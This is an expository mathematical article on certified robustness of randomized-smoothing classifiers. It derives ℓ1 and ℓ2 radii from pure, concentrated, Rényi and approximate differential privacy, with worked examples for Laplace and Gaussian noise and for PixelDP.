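# Deriving certified robustness radii from pure, concentrated and Rényi differential privacy

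## What do private computations and robust classifiers have in common?

Differential privacy requires that changing one person's record in a database shift the output probabilities of a randomized computation only by a bounded amount. Cryptographers and statisticians developed it from 2006 on so that analysts could publish statistics without exposing the people in the data. Certified robustness requires that no sufficiently small change to an input, such as an image, change the label a classifier assigns to it. Both conditions require nearby inputs to produce similar outputs, and a proof of differential privacy can be used to derive a radius around an input within which the label provably stays the same.

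Such a radius is useful because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic example of a small sticker on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car mistake the sign for a yield sign. Most early defences were heuristics, and attackers broke many of them soon after publication. This led researchers to develop certified defences, which rest on a theorem that rules out every attack up to a stated size, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

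A radius means very little unless its norm is stated, because the size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The classifier receives x + Δ, where x is the clean input, a vector of d numbers (pixel intensities, say), and Δ is the perturbation. The ℓ1 norm of Δ is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single number. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072. If every number changes by 0.01, the perturbation has ℓ∞ norm 0.01, ℓ2 norm about 0.55 and ℓ1 norm 30.72. If a single number changes by 0.5, all three norms equal 0.5. The first perturbation is 50 times smaller than the second in ℓ∞, about the same size in ℓ2, and about 60 times larger in ℓ1.

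A certified radius is a distance r, in a stated norm, such that the classifier provably gives the same label at x and at every x + Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ r. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this guarantee only ties the prediction on the perturbed input to the prediction on the clean one, which may be wrong. The certified radius is also a lower bound, so there may or may not be an adversarial example beyond it.

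An ordinary neural network gives little purchase for a proof of this kind, since a tiny change in its input can swing its output a long way. Randomized smoothing gets round the problem with noise. In the terms of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the original network is the base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g returns, at x, the label that f gives most often on randomly perturbed copies of x. Two numbers sum up how f behaves on those copies, in the notation of *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019):

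$$p_A=\Pr[f(x+\eta)=c_A],\qquad p_B=\max_{c\neq c_A}\Pr[f(x+\eta)=c],$$

where η is the noise and $c_A$ the most likely label. Nobody can compute these exactly for a real network. In practice one runs f on many noisy copies and takes a confidence bound, but it is easier to derive the radii first as if $p_A$ and $p_B$ were known.

### Pixels in place of records

A randomized mechanism M maps an input to a probability distribution over outputs. In the original setting the input is a database with one row per person, and two databases are neighbours when they differ in one row. M satisfies pure differential privacy, or ε-DP, if for all neighbours x and x′ and every set S of outputs

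$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S].$$

In *Rényi Differential Privacy*, Mironov (2017) analyses randomized response, a survey technique. Suppose a respondent answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely otherwise. A reported "yes" is then three times as likely when the true answer is yes as when it is no, so the mechanism satisfies ε-DP with ε = ln 3, about 1.10.

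Nothing in the inequality mentions people or tables. The specifics all sit in the word "neighbours", and one is free to redefine it. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026), which develops the theory inside a proof assistant, takes an arbitrary relation on the set of inputs. Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues (2013), in *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics*, had earlier replaced the relation with a distance. Their metric differential privacy requires, for every pair of inputs,

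$$\Pr[M(x)\in S]\le e^{d(x,x')}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S],$$

so that the closer two inputs lie, the harder it must be to tell their outputs apart. Ordinary ε-DP is the case where d(x, x′) is ε times the number of differing rows. One of their applications was location data: a person may not mind revealing that they are in Paris and mind very much revealing which building they are in. Among their example metrics are the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances, exactly the ones that the study of adversarial examples uses.

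Lecuyer and colleagues applied differential privacy to classifiers in a defence called PixelDP. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the rows, and counted two images as neighbours when the p-norm of their difference was small enough. The connection is now familiar enough that Zhao (2026) devotes a section to it in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory.

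If "neighbouring" means "within distance r", then ε is best treated as a function ε(r), because for a fixed amount of noise, a guarantee over a larger ball requires a larger ε. In database theory, the group privacy rule gives a cruder version of this function by turning a guarantee for inputs at distance one into a guarantee for inputs further apart. For ε-DP, this rule multiplies ε by the number of differing rows. When the mechanism only adds noise to a vector, one can often calculate ε(r) directly instead.

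*A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Yger and colleagues, 2019) shows that robustness and Rényi differential privacy (a relaxation defined below) are the same condition once both use the same notion of closeness. This is correct, but the proof only compares two definitions, and it works because the paper's definition of robustness requires the *distribution* of outputs to stay close. A user of a classifier cares about the winning label. The distribution can move a good deal before the label changes if $p_A$ is 0.99, but hardly at all if $p_A$ is 0.51 and $p_B$ is 0.49. The equivalence therefore supplies only part of a certificate, which also depends on $p_A$ and $p_B$.

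### Why the network does not matter

The inequality for ε-DP holds for every set S, and this is what makes the method work for neural networks. Let M be the mechanism that outputs the noisy input x + η and nothing else. Now take any base classifier f and any label c, and let $S_c$ be the set of all points z with f(z) = c. For a deep network this set can have a hopelessly complicated shape. That makes no difference, because the privacy inequality covers it anyway:

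$$\Pr[f(x+\eta)=c]=\Pr[M(x)\in S_c]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S_c]=e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[f(x'+\eta)=c].$$

The probability of each label therefore obeys the same bound as the noise. Privacy researchers call this property post-processing, meaning that further computation on a private output cannot weaken the guarantee. It also holds for the relaxed definitions, because applying the same computation to two distributions cannot increase the relevant divergence between them. The proof does not depend on the internal structure of f, so the result holds for any depth, activation functions and training method.

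The one condition is that f must work from the noisy data alone. Lecuyer and colleagues allow the noise to enter at an inner layer of the network, so they have to exclude any connection that lets clean data bypass the noise and bound how much the earlier layers can magnify a perturbation. Adding the noise directly to the input avoids both complications.

The generality can also make the bound loose. If a classifier ignores its input, its output distribution does not change when the input does, but the bound still allows a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Any certificate that uses only the noise and the pair $p_A$, $p_B$ has to hold for the worst network with those two probabilities, so it may well be pessimistic for the network actually in use.

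Here, "privacy" means that the small details of a test input have little influence on the label it receives. The aim is not to keep the image secret. The guarantee doesn't protect the training data either, and it holds even if the base classifier has memorised every training image. Private training applies the same definitions to a different "database", the training set, to limit the influence of single examples on the finished model. Lecuyer and colleagues describe the two uses as orthogonal.

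### Four ways to bound the shift

Pure differential privacy limits the ratio of probabilities for every output, however rare. If two Gaussian curves have slightly different centres, the ratio of their heights grows without limit in the tails, so, as Mironov notes, the Gaussian mechanism does not satisfy ε-DP for any ε. The relaxations differ in how they treat such rare outputs.

Let P and Q be the output distributions at two neighbouring inputs. The privacy loss ln(P(z)/Q(z)) is the log of how much more likely the output z is under P than under Q, and it is a random variable when z is drawn from P. Pure DP caps the loss at ε for every output. Approximate differential privacy, (ε, δ)-DP, adds δ to the right-hand side of the inequality, so the loss can exceed ε with small probability. The matching divergence is the hockey-stick divergence, which *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially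 Private Mechanisms* (2026) defines as the largest value of P(S) − γQ(S) over all sets S. A mechanism is (ε, δ)-DP exactly when this divergence, at γ = $e^{\varepsilon}$, is at most δ for all neighbouring inputs, a fact that *Private Counting from Anonymous Messages* (2021) credits to Barthe and Olmedo. One pair (ε, δ) fixes a single threshold. The privacy profile records the smallest δ for every ε, and *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) relates it to the trade-off functions of hypothesis testing.

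The other two definitions use moments. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 is

$$D_\alpha(P\Vert Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\!\left[\left(\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

A higher order gives more weight to outputs where the ratio is large, and the divergence never falls as α rises. As α goes to infinity, the divergence approaches the maximum log ratio, the quantity that pure DP bounds. Rényi differential privacy (RDP) bounds the divergence at one order. Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which Bun and Steinke (2016) introduced in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, bounds it at all orders by a straight line through the origin. The last column of the table gives the values for the survey respondent above.

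| Definition | Condition for all neighbours | Divergence | Randomized response at 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure, ε-DP | $P(S)\le e^{\varepsilon}Q(S)$ for every S | Maximum divergence: $\sup_z \ln\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\le\varepsilon$ | ε ≈ 1.10 |
| Approximate, (ε, δ)-DP | $P(S)\le e^{\varepsilon}Q(S)+\delta$ for every S | Hockey-stick at one threshold: $\sup_S\,[P(S)-e^{\varepsilon}Q(S)]\le\delta$ | δ = 0.25 at $e^{\varepsilon}=2$ |
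| Rényi, (α, ε)-RDP | $\mathbb{E}_Q[(P/Q)^{\alpha}]\le e^{(\alpha-1)\varepsilon}$ for one α | Rényi at one order: $D_\alpha(P\Vert Q)\le\varepsilon$ | ε ≈ 0.85 at α = 2 |
| Zero-concentrated, ρ-zCDP | $\mathbb{E}_Q[(P/Q)^{\alpha}]\le e^{(\alpha-1)\rho\alpha}$ for every α > 1 | A line over all orders: $D_\alpha(P\Vert Q)\le\rho\alpha$ | ρ ≈ 0.55 |

Three of the rows contain an ε, but each defines it differently. The 1.10 in the first row and the 0.85 in the Rényi row describe the same survey. The Rényi figure is lower because it averages the privacy loss instead of taking its maximum, not because the survey is more private.

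zCDP uses a bound linear in α because the Rényi divergence between a Gaussian and a shifted copy of itself is exactly proportional to α. For Gaussian noise, the bound therefore holds with equality at every order. For other noise, the linear bound can be well above the true curve. Mironov gives this as the reason to work with one order at a time, which places a weaker requirement on the mechanism and allows more accurate numerical results.

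### What implies what

Bun and Steinke proved that every ε-DP mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP with ρ = ε²/2. Under ε-DP, the ratio P/Q always lies between $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and $e^{\varepsilon}$, and its average under Q is 1. Moving all the probability to the two endpoints while keeping that average can only raise the α-th moment, so the worst case is the two-point one, which is randomized response. An inequality for hyperbolic sines then bounds the moment in that case. For ε = ln 3, the theorem gives ρ ≈ 0.60, which is close to the true value of 0.55 in the table.

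From zCDP to RDP there is nothing to prove: ρ-zCDP gives (α, ρα)-RDP for each α > 1. Getting from there to approximate DP takes a result of Mironov's, that (α, ε)-RDP implies (ε + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), δ)-DP for any δ between 0 and 1. Put ρα in place of ε, and the first parameter becomes

$$\rho\alpha+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha-1}.$$

A larger α raises the first term and lowers the second. The best choice, $\alpha=1+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/\rho}$, yields Bun and Steinke's conversion, in which ρ-zCDP implies $(\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)},\,\delta)$-DP for every such δ.

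Pure DP implies zero-concentrated DP, which implies Rényi DP, which implies approximate DP. The converses do not hold in general, because an (ε, δ)-DP mechanism may, with probability δ, produce an output that is impossible under the neighbouring input. The privacy loss is then infinite, and so is every Rényi divergence of order above 1.

Each step along the chain can also lose information. For example, a mechanism that satisfies ε-DP with ε = 1 also satisfies 0.5-zCDP, which the second conversion turns into (5.30, 10⁻⁵)-DP when δ = 10⁻⁵. This guarantee is correct but far weaker than the original (1, 0)-DP. The certified radius can therefore depend considerably on where in the chain one converts to a distance.

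Two papers from 2016 define "concentrated differential privacy" differently. Dwork and Rothblum (2016), who introduced the idea in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, required the privacy loss to have mean at most μ and its deviations from that mean to be subgaussian with parameter τ, meaning roughly that their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation τ. Bun and Steinke, who had seen an early draft, dropped the separate condition on the mean and bounded the Rényi divergences instead, which amounts to requiring the privacy loss to be concentrated around zero. Their requirement is weaker, since a mechanism that meets the original one with μ = τ²/2 also satisfies (τ²/2)-zCDP.

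The choice between the original definition of concentrated differential privacy and zCDP is mostly a matter of convenience for a privacy engineer, but it matters more for certification because the entire neural network in a smoothed classifier is post-processing. Bun and Steinke give a counterexample showing that post-processing can weaken the original guarantee, though only by constant factors. The zCDP guarantee still holds for the network's output with the same ρ, so zCDP is the version to use for deriving radii.

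### From a bound to a radius

Every derivation of a radius from one of these definitions follows the same three steps.

1. Bound the divergence between the noise centred at x and the noise centred at x + Δ, as a function of the distance r ≥ ‖Δ‖.
2. Find the smallest divergence at which the top label can change, given $p_A$ and $p_B$.
3. Solve for the largest r at which the first quantity stays below the second.

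By post-processing, the bound from step 1 also applies to the label probabilities. If this bound is smaller than the minimum divergence needed to change the label, no perturbation of size r can change it. Zheng and colleagues use this argument with the largest value of $D_\alpha/\alpha$ over all orders α, which is the smallest ρ for which zCDP holds.

Step 1 involves the noise and the norm but not the classifier. Step 2 involves two probabilities but neither the noise nor the norm, so one can work it out once for each privacy definition and reuse it. However, this separation can make the certified radius smaller, because step 2 has to allow for any output distribution within the given divergence, including some that no shift of the noise could produce. The resulting radius is always valid, but it may fall short of the tight certificate, the largest radius valid for every base classifier with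 the given $p_A$ and $p_B$.

To compare the definitions, suppose that at some clean input the smoothed classifier has $p_A$ = 0.99 and $p_B$ = 0.01, and that the noise has scale 1, meaning σ = 1 for Gaussian noise and b = 1 for Laplace noise. At this scale the Laplace noise has the larger standard deviation, √2 rather than 1. Setting the scale to 1 loses no generality, because every radius is proportional to the scale when $p_A$ and $p_B$ are fixed. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, only two labels have nonzero probability at the clean input, and the top label loses its lead once both probabilities reach 0.5.

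## How does pure differential privacy give a radius?

In the running example, the runner-up's probability must rise from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, before the label can change. Under ε-DP, no event can become more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, so the label cannot change while $\varepsilon < \ln 50 \approx 3.91$. With more than two labels, the argument needs a little more care because the top label can also lose probability to labels other than the runner-up.

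### Two conditions on ε

Write x′ = x + Δ, and let $p'_c$ be the probability of label c at x′. The inequality for ε-DP holds in both directions, since x is as much a neighbour of x′ as x′ is of x. For the top label A it says that $p_A\le e^{\varepsilon}p'_A$, and for any other label c it says that $p'_c\le e^{\varepsilon}p_c$. Since $p_c$ is at most $p_B$,

$$p'_A\ge e^{-\varepsilon}p_A,\qquad p'_c\le e^{\varepsilon}p_B .$$

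Label A still leads at x′ if the lower bound on its probability exceeds the upper bound on everyone else's. That happens when $e^{-\varepsilon}p_A>e^{\varepsilon}p_B$, or

$$\varepsilon<\tfrac12\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}\qquad\text{(ratio condition)}.$$

This is the robustness condition of Lecuyer and colleagues with δ set to zero. They state it for a network's average scores instead of its vote shares. The same bound applies to both because ε-DP bounds the probability that a score exceeds any threshold t, and the average of a score between 0 and 1 is the integral of that probability over t from 0 to 1.

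In the running example, the ratio condition allows ε up to ½ ln 99, about 2.30, well short of 3.91, because it treats the two labels separately. At ε = 2.30 the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 9.95, and the worst case under the condition is that A's probability falls to 0.0995 while B's rises to 0.0995. This case cannot arise, because the two probabilities would sum to about 0.2, and with only two labels they must sum to 1.

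To rule it out, apply the inequality to the event "any label but A", which has probability $1-p_A$ at x:

$$1-p'_A\le e^{\varepsilon}(1-p_A),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p'_A\ge 1-e^{\varepsilon}(1-p_A).$$

Comparing this lower bound with the same upper bound $e^{\varepsilon}p_B$ gives $e^{\varepsilon}(1-p_A+p_B)<1$, or

$$\varepsilon<-\ln(1-p_A+p_B)\qquad\text{(complement condition)}.$$

With 0.99 and 0.01, this is −ln 0.02, which matches the earlier 3.91. Either condition is enough, so the certificate uses whichever allows the larger ε.

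| $p_A$ | $p_B$ | Left for other labels | Ratio condition: ε below | Complement condition: ε below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 2.30 | **3.91** |
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.45 | **1.90** |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 | **2.25** | 2.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | **1.96** | 0.67 |

Which condition is better depends on how much probability the remaining labels can absorb. In the last row's worst case for the ratio condition, A and B are tied at 0.071 and the other labels total 0.859. Those labels started at 0.49 and can grow by a factor of up to 7.07, so they can absorb the difference, and the ratio condition is the better one here. When only two labels have any probability, the complement condition is never worse, because $4p_A(1-p_A)$ cannot exceed 1.

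No other argument can improve on these two without using some property of the noise beyond its ε. At the larger of the two thresholds, there are always label probabilities for x′ that satisfy every inequality in the definition of ε-DP and leave A and B exactly tied.

In practice, most implementations set $p_B$ to $1-p_A$ instead of estimating it. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) notes that earlier papers usually do this in their experiments, although they state their guarantees in terms of both probabilities. The complement condition then becomes ε < −ln(2(1 − $p_A$)), and the ratio condition is no longer needed. This is safe because $p_B$ cannot be larger than $1-p_A$, but it can lose certificates. The classifier in the last row of the table would get none, although its top label is fifty times as likely as any other.

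### From ε to a distance

Both conditions limit ε, so we need to know how ε grows with the size of the perturbation. Suppose we know only that a mechanism satisfies ε-DP for inputs at distance one or less. An input at a whole-number distance r can be reached in r steps of length one. Each step multiplies the probability of an event by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so r steps multiply it by at most $e^{r\varepsilon}$. This is why the group privacy rule is linear for pure DP. The label is therefore safe at every whole-number distance r for which rε is below the threshold from the table. For distances in between, the number of steps is rounded up, so a perturbation of size 2.5 has a privacy parameter of 3ε.

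For noise with a known density one can skip the walk and compute ε directly. Laplace noise of scale b, drawn independently for each of the d numbers in the input, has the density

$$q_x(z)=\frac{1}{(2b)^d}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-x\rVert_1}{b}\right)$$

when its centre is x. The ratio of the densities centred at x and at x′ is

$$\frac{q_x(z)}{q_{x'}(z)}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert z-x'\rVert_1-\lVert z-x\rVert_1}{b}\right)\le\exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert_1}{b}\right),$$

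by the triangle inequality. If the ratio of densities never exceeds a bound, neither does the ratio of probabilities of any event, which one gets by integrating the densities. So ε = ‖Δ‖₁/b, or, as Zheng and colleagues put it, Laplace noise of scale b satisfies ε-DP throughout the ℓ1 ball of radius bε. The growth is exactly linear, with no rounding for distances that are not whole numbers. The certified radius is

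$$r=b\cdot\max\left\{\tfrac12\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B},\;-\ln(1-p_A+p_B)\right\}$$

in the ℓ1 norm. (Strictly, the label is safe at every distance below r, and at r itself there may be a tie.) In the running example the ratio condition alone gives 2.30b and the complement condition gives 3.91b.

The dimension d does not appear in the formula, but the ℓ1 norm adds up changes over all pixels, so even a small change to every pixel can exceed the radius. With pixel intensities between 0 and 1 and b = 0.25, the radius is 0.98. This covers changing a single number in the image by 0.5, but changing every number in a 32-by-32 colour image by 0.01 would require a radius of 30.72.

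Anyone implementing this should check whether a noise parameter is the scale b or the standard deviation, which for Laplace noise is √2 b. Lecuyer and colleagues use σ for the standard deviation when they define the noise, and include the √2. Their certification procedure omits the √2, which is correct only if σ now means the scale. Using the standard deviation in the procedure's formula would give a radius 41 per cent too large.

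Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) also derive the complement condition, by a different method, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*. They start from the Rényi divergence between two Laplace distributions and let its order tend to infinity. The divergence then tends to ‖Δ‖₁/b, and the smallest divergence that could change the label tends to −ln(1 − $p_A$ + $p_B$). The two derivations must agree because the Rényi bound at infinite order is ε-DP.

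### Why nothing is lost with two labels

A certificate from ε-DP uses one number to describe the noise. One would expect to pay for this, since the Laplace distribution has a definite shape and the bound ignores nearly all of it. Teng, Lee and Yuan (2019), in *ℓ1 Adversarial Robustness Certificates*, did use the shape. Their certificate for Laplace noise, as Yang and colleagues restate it, is

$$r=b\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p_A)},$$

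and it is tight. But this is exactly the complement condition with $p_B=1-p_A$, so with two labels the cruder method turns out to cost nothing at all.

To see why, think of the region where the base classifier returns B as a statistical test. The test looks at a noisy input and has to say whether the noise was centred at x or at x′, and it answers "x′" whenever the input falls in the region. Its false-alarm rate a is the probability of B at x, which is $1-p_A$. Its miss rate is the probability that the classifier still returns A at x′, which is $p'_A$. The lowest miss rate that any test can reach, as a function of a, is the trade-off curve of the noise, and for an attacker it is the furthest down that A's probability can go. When the perturbation changes a single number in the input by t times b, the Laplace curve has three pieces:

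$$T(a)=\begin{cases}1-e^{t}a & \text{for } 0\le a\le\tfrac12e^{-t},\\[2pt] \dfrac{e^{-t}}{4a} & \text{for } \tfrac12e^{-t}\le a\le\tfrac12,\\[6pt] e^{-t}(1-a) & \text{for } a\ge\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) derives the upper two pieces as the lowest probability the top label can fall to. The two straight pieces are the limits that ε-DP imposes with ε = t. The Laplace distribution gives a stronger guarantee than ε-DP alone only on the curved middle piece.

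With two labels, A loses its lead when its probability reaches ½. On the top piece, T(a) = ½ when a = ½$e^{-t}$, which is where the straight line ends and the curve begins. So as long as the label is safe, we are on the straight line, where the ε-DP bound is exact. In the running example, a is 0.01. The ε-DP bound and the true curve both give A a probability of at least 0.80 at t = 3 and at least 0.50 at t = 3.91. At t = 4.5, the ε-DP bound is 0.10 and the true curve gives 0.28, but the label may already have changed by then.

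Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, explain the straight line by deriving the distribution of the likelihood ratio between two Laplace distributions whose centres differ by t scales in one coordinate. The ratio of the shifted density to the clean one never exceeds $e^t$, and it equals $e^t$ everywhere beyond the new centre. That region has clean probability ½$e^{-t}$. If a label's region lies inside it, the label's probability grows by the full factor that ε-DP allows.

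This also makes it easy to build a classifier showing that no larger radius can be certified. Let f return B whenever one particular pixel of the noisy input exceeds its clean value by more than 3.91b, and A otherwise. Laplace noise exceeds 3.91b with probability 0.01, so $p_A$ is 0.99. If an attacker raises that pixel by 3.91b, the noise is centred on the boundary and f returns B half the time. The certified radius is the distance to this classifier's boundary. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that the tight ℓ1 radius is the value that one coordinate of the noise stays below with probability $p_A$. Their result holds for any noise with independent, identically distributed coordinates whose density is symmetric and log-concave (its logarithm curves downwards or is straight on each side).

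The attacker in this example uses the whole budget on one pixel, which is the best choice against Laplace noise. If the attacker split the same 3.91b equally between two pixels, the region where the likelihood ratio reaches 50 would have clean probability 0.005 instead of 0.01. A label with clean probability 0.01 could then no longer become fifty times as likely, so A would remain the most probable label.

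Yang and colleagues also give a short proof of the tight radius that follows the perturbation in tiny steps. Moving the centre of the noise by a small ℓ1 distance h can raise the probability p of any region by at most hp/b, provided p is at most ½. At this maximum rate p grows exponentially, so it takes a distance of b ln(1/(2(1 − $p_A$))) to rise from $1-p_A$ to ½. This is the group privacy argument with infinitely short steps, and for Laplace noise every step can reach the bound.

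With more than two labels, applying the trade-off curve to A and B separately gives a tight radius of ½b ln($p_A/p_B$) when $p_A$ is at most ½. The ratio condition gives the same radius, so pure DP again loses nothing. When $p_A$ is above ½, the tight radius is −½b ln(4$p_B$(1 − $p_A$)), and the ε-DP certificate can fall below it. For $p_A$ = 0.90 and $p_B$ = 0.05 the loss is small, with a certificate of 1.90b against a tight radius of 1.96b, but for $p_B$ = 0.01 the values are 2.25b and 2.76b. This happens because the density falls by the full factor $e^{-t}$ only on a region with clean probability ½, and the region for a label with probability 0.9 is too large to fit inside it.

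*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results for both certificates with Laplace noise on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. With noise-augmented training, the networks correctly label 55.7 per cent of test images with a certified ℓ1 radius of at least 0.5 under the certificate of Lecuyer and colleagues, and 60.4 per cent under that of Teng and colleagues. At radius 1 the figures are 33.2 and 38.8 per cent, but at radius 2 the certificate of Lecuyer and colleagues does slightly better, with 17.0 per cent to 16.3. The better formula of Teng and colleagues therefore seems to gain only a few percentage points in practice, and only at the smaller radii.

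### Why Gaussian noise gets no radius

Gaussian noise is the usual choice for smoothing, but it satisfies ε-DP for no finite ε, so pure DP cannot certify it. The log of the ratio between the density centred at x′ and the one centred at x is

$$\ln\frac{q_{x'}(z)}{q_x(z)}=\frac{\Delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The dot product increases without limit as z moves away from x in the direction of Δ. This happens because the log of a Gaussian density is a parabola, and the difference between two shifted parabolas keeps growing. Laplace noise avoids the problem because the log of its density falls in a straight line on each side of the centre, so far from the centres two shifted copies are parallel and their difference stays constant.

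The outputs that make the density ratio unbounded are extremely rare. With Gaussian noise of σ = 1 and a perturbation Δ of ℓ2 norm 0.1, the ratio exceeds 50 only if the noise is more than 39 standard deviations out in the direction of Δ, which has probability below 10⁻³⁰⁰. In practice, a classifier will never see such an input, but ε-DP requires the ratio to be bounded at every possible output, so the derivation gives a radius of zero.

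The classifier may still be robust when the likelihood ratio is unbounded. The one-coordinate rule of Yang and colleagues also applies to Gaussian noise, and in the running example it gives a tight ℓ1 radius of 2.33σ. With uniform noise on the interval from −λ to λ in each coordinate, any shift makes some previously impossible outputs possible, so the likelihood ratio there is infinite. But the tight ℓ1 radius is 2λ($p_A$ − ½), or 0.98λ in the example.

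## How does approximate differential privacy give a radius for Gaussian noise?

Approximate differential privacy can give a certified radius for Gaussian noise because its additive allowance δ covers the rare outputs at which the likelihood ratio exceeds $e^{\varepsilon}$. Lecuyer and colleagues used this definition to build PixelDP, the first method to derive a certified radius from privacy. Most people now call the construction randomized smoothing, a name that *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* introduced because its sharper analysis does not use differential privacy.

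### From events to average scores

The definition of (ε, δ)-DP bounds the probabilities of events, but a network usually returns a score between 0 and 1 for each label. PixelDP averages each score over the noise and picks the label with the highest average. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore prove a lemma, the expected output stability bound, that extends the inequality from event probabilities to average scores.

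Let Y(x) be the score of one label on a noisy copy of x, and let x′ = x + Δ be a neighbouring input. As in the pure case, the mean score is the integral, over all thresholds t, of the probability that the score exceeds t:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(x)]=\int_0^1\Pr[Y(x)>t]\,dt .$$

For each t, "the score exceeds t" is an ordinary event, so the privacy inequality applies to it. Integrating both sides gives

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(x)]\le\int_0^1\left(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[Y(x')>t]+\delta\right)dt=e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[Y(x')]+\delta .$$

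The last term is δ because the scores lie in an interval of length 1. If they ranged from 0 to b, it would be bδ. The lemma would fail for unbounded scores, because a change in an event of probability δ could then move the mean by any amount.

The scores must also be nonnegative. An early version of the paper wrongly stated the lemma for negative outputs too. A mechanism that always outputs −1 satisfies (ε, 0)-DP for every ε, but the lemma would then imply −1 ≤ −$e^{\varepsilon}$, which is false for any positive ε. The error did not affect classification, and the corrected version handles the positive and negative parts of the output separately, so the method still extends to regression.

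If the network gives a score of 1 to the label it chooses and 0 to the rest, the average score of label c is the probability $p_c$. Lecuyer and colleagues tried both kinds of score and certified more images with 0-or-1 scores, partly because these push the averages further apart. The rest of the derivation is the same for both.

### The robustness condition

Suppose that some label c has caught up with A at x′, so that $p'_A\le p'_c$. Applying the inequality once to A and once to c gives a chain:

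$$p_A\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}p'_A+\delta\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}p'_c+\delta\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\left(e^{\varepsilon}p_c+\delta\right)+\delta\;\le\;e^{2\varepsilon}p_B+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\delta .$$

If $p_A$ is larger than the right-hand side, the chain is impossible and no label can have caught up. This is PixelDP's robustness condition:

$$p_A>e^{2\varepsilon}p_B+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta .$$

When δ = 0, the condition reduces to the ratio condition for pure DP. One δ accounts for how much probability A may lose, and the other, multiplied by $e^{\varepsilon}$, accounts for how much its rival may gain. In the running example with ε = 1, the first term on the right is 0.074, so the condition holds for every δ below 0.246.

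### δ is not a failure rate

A certificate with δ = 0.246 is never wrong, provided $p_A$ and $p_B$ are correct, even though this δ is far larger than is usual in privacy work. *Randomized Response Surveys*, from the open-source privacy software project OpenDP, gives typical values around 10⁻⁵ or smaller. It adds that people often interpret δ as the probability that the guarantee fails, which is useful as intuition but not quite correct. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020) calls δ "a broken probability" and repeats the phrase when restating PixelDP's condition. That interpretation would wrongly imply that a certificate with δ = 0.246 fails about one time in four.

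A mechanism that outputs the exact image with probability 0.1 and a blank image otherwise satisfies (0, 0.1)-DP. It is a terrible privacy mechanism because it reveals the whole image one time in ten. Suppose a base classifier receives its output and returns A on both the blank image and the clean image x, so that $p_A$ = 1. An attacker who can change the classifier's answer on the exact image affects only a tenth of the draws. A still has probability 0.9, so the smoothed classifier is certain to return A.

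The smoothed label depends on the probabilities of the labels, not on any single draw of the noise. A failure of probability δ can shift each of those probabilities by at most δ, and the robustness condition already allows for this shift. Lecuyer and colleagues state that their test has no failure probability for any δ. The only risk of error comes from estimating $p_A$ and $p_B$ from a finite number of noisy copies, and taking more copies makes that risk as small as one likes.

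δ therefore does not need to be small in a certificate. It is a free parameter, and the best value is the one that gives the largest radius.

### The classical calibration

The remaining step is to find how far apart two inputs can be before Gaussian noise stops satisfying a given (ε, δ). The classical answer comes from Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, the standard textbook. Solved for the distance, it says that noise of scale σ satisfies (ε, δ)-DP throughout the ℓ2 ball of radius

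$$r=\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}},\qquad 0<\varepsilon\le1 .$$

For fixed σ and δ, doubling the distance doubles ε. Group privacy alone gives a weaker guarantee because reaching x′ in two steps also doubles ε but increases δ to (1 + $e^{\varepsilon}$)δ, by the same chain of inequalities as above.

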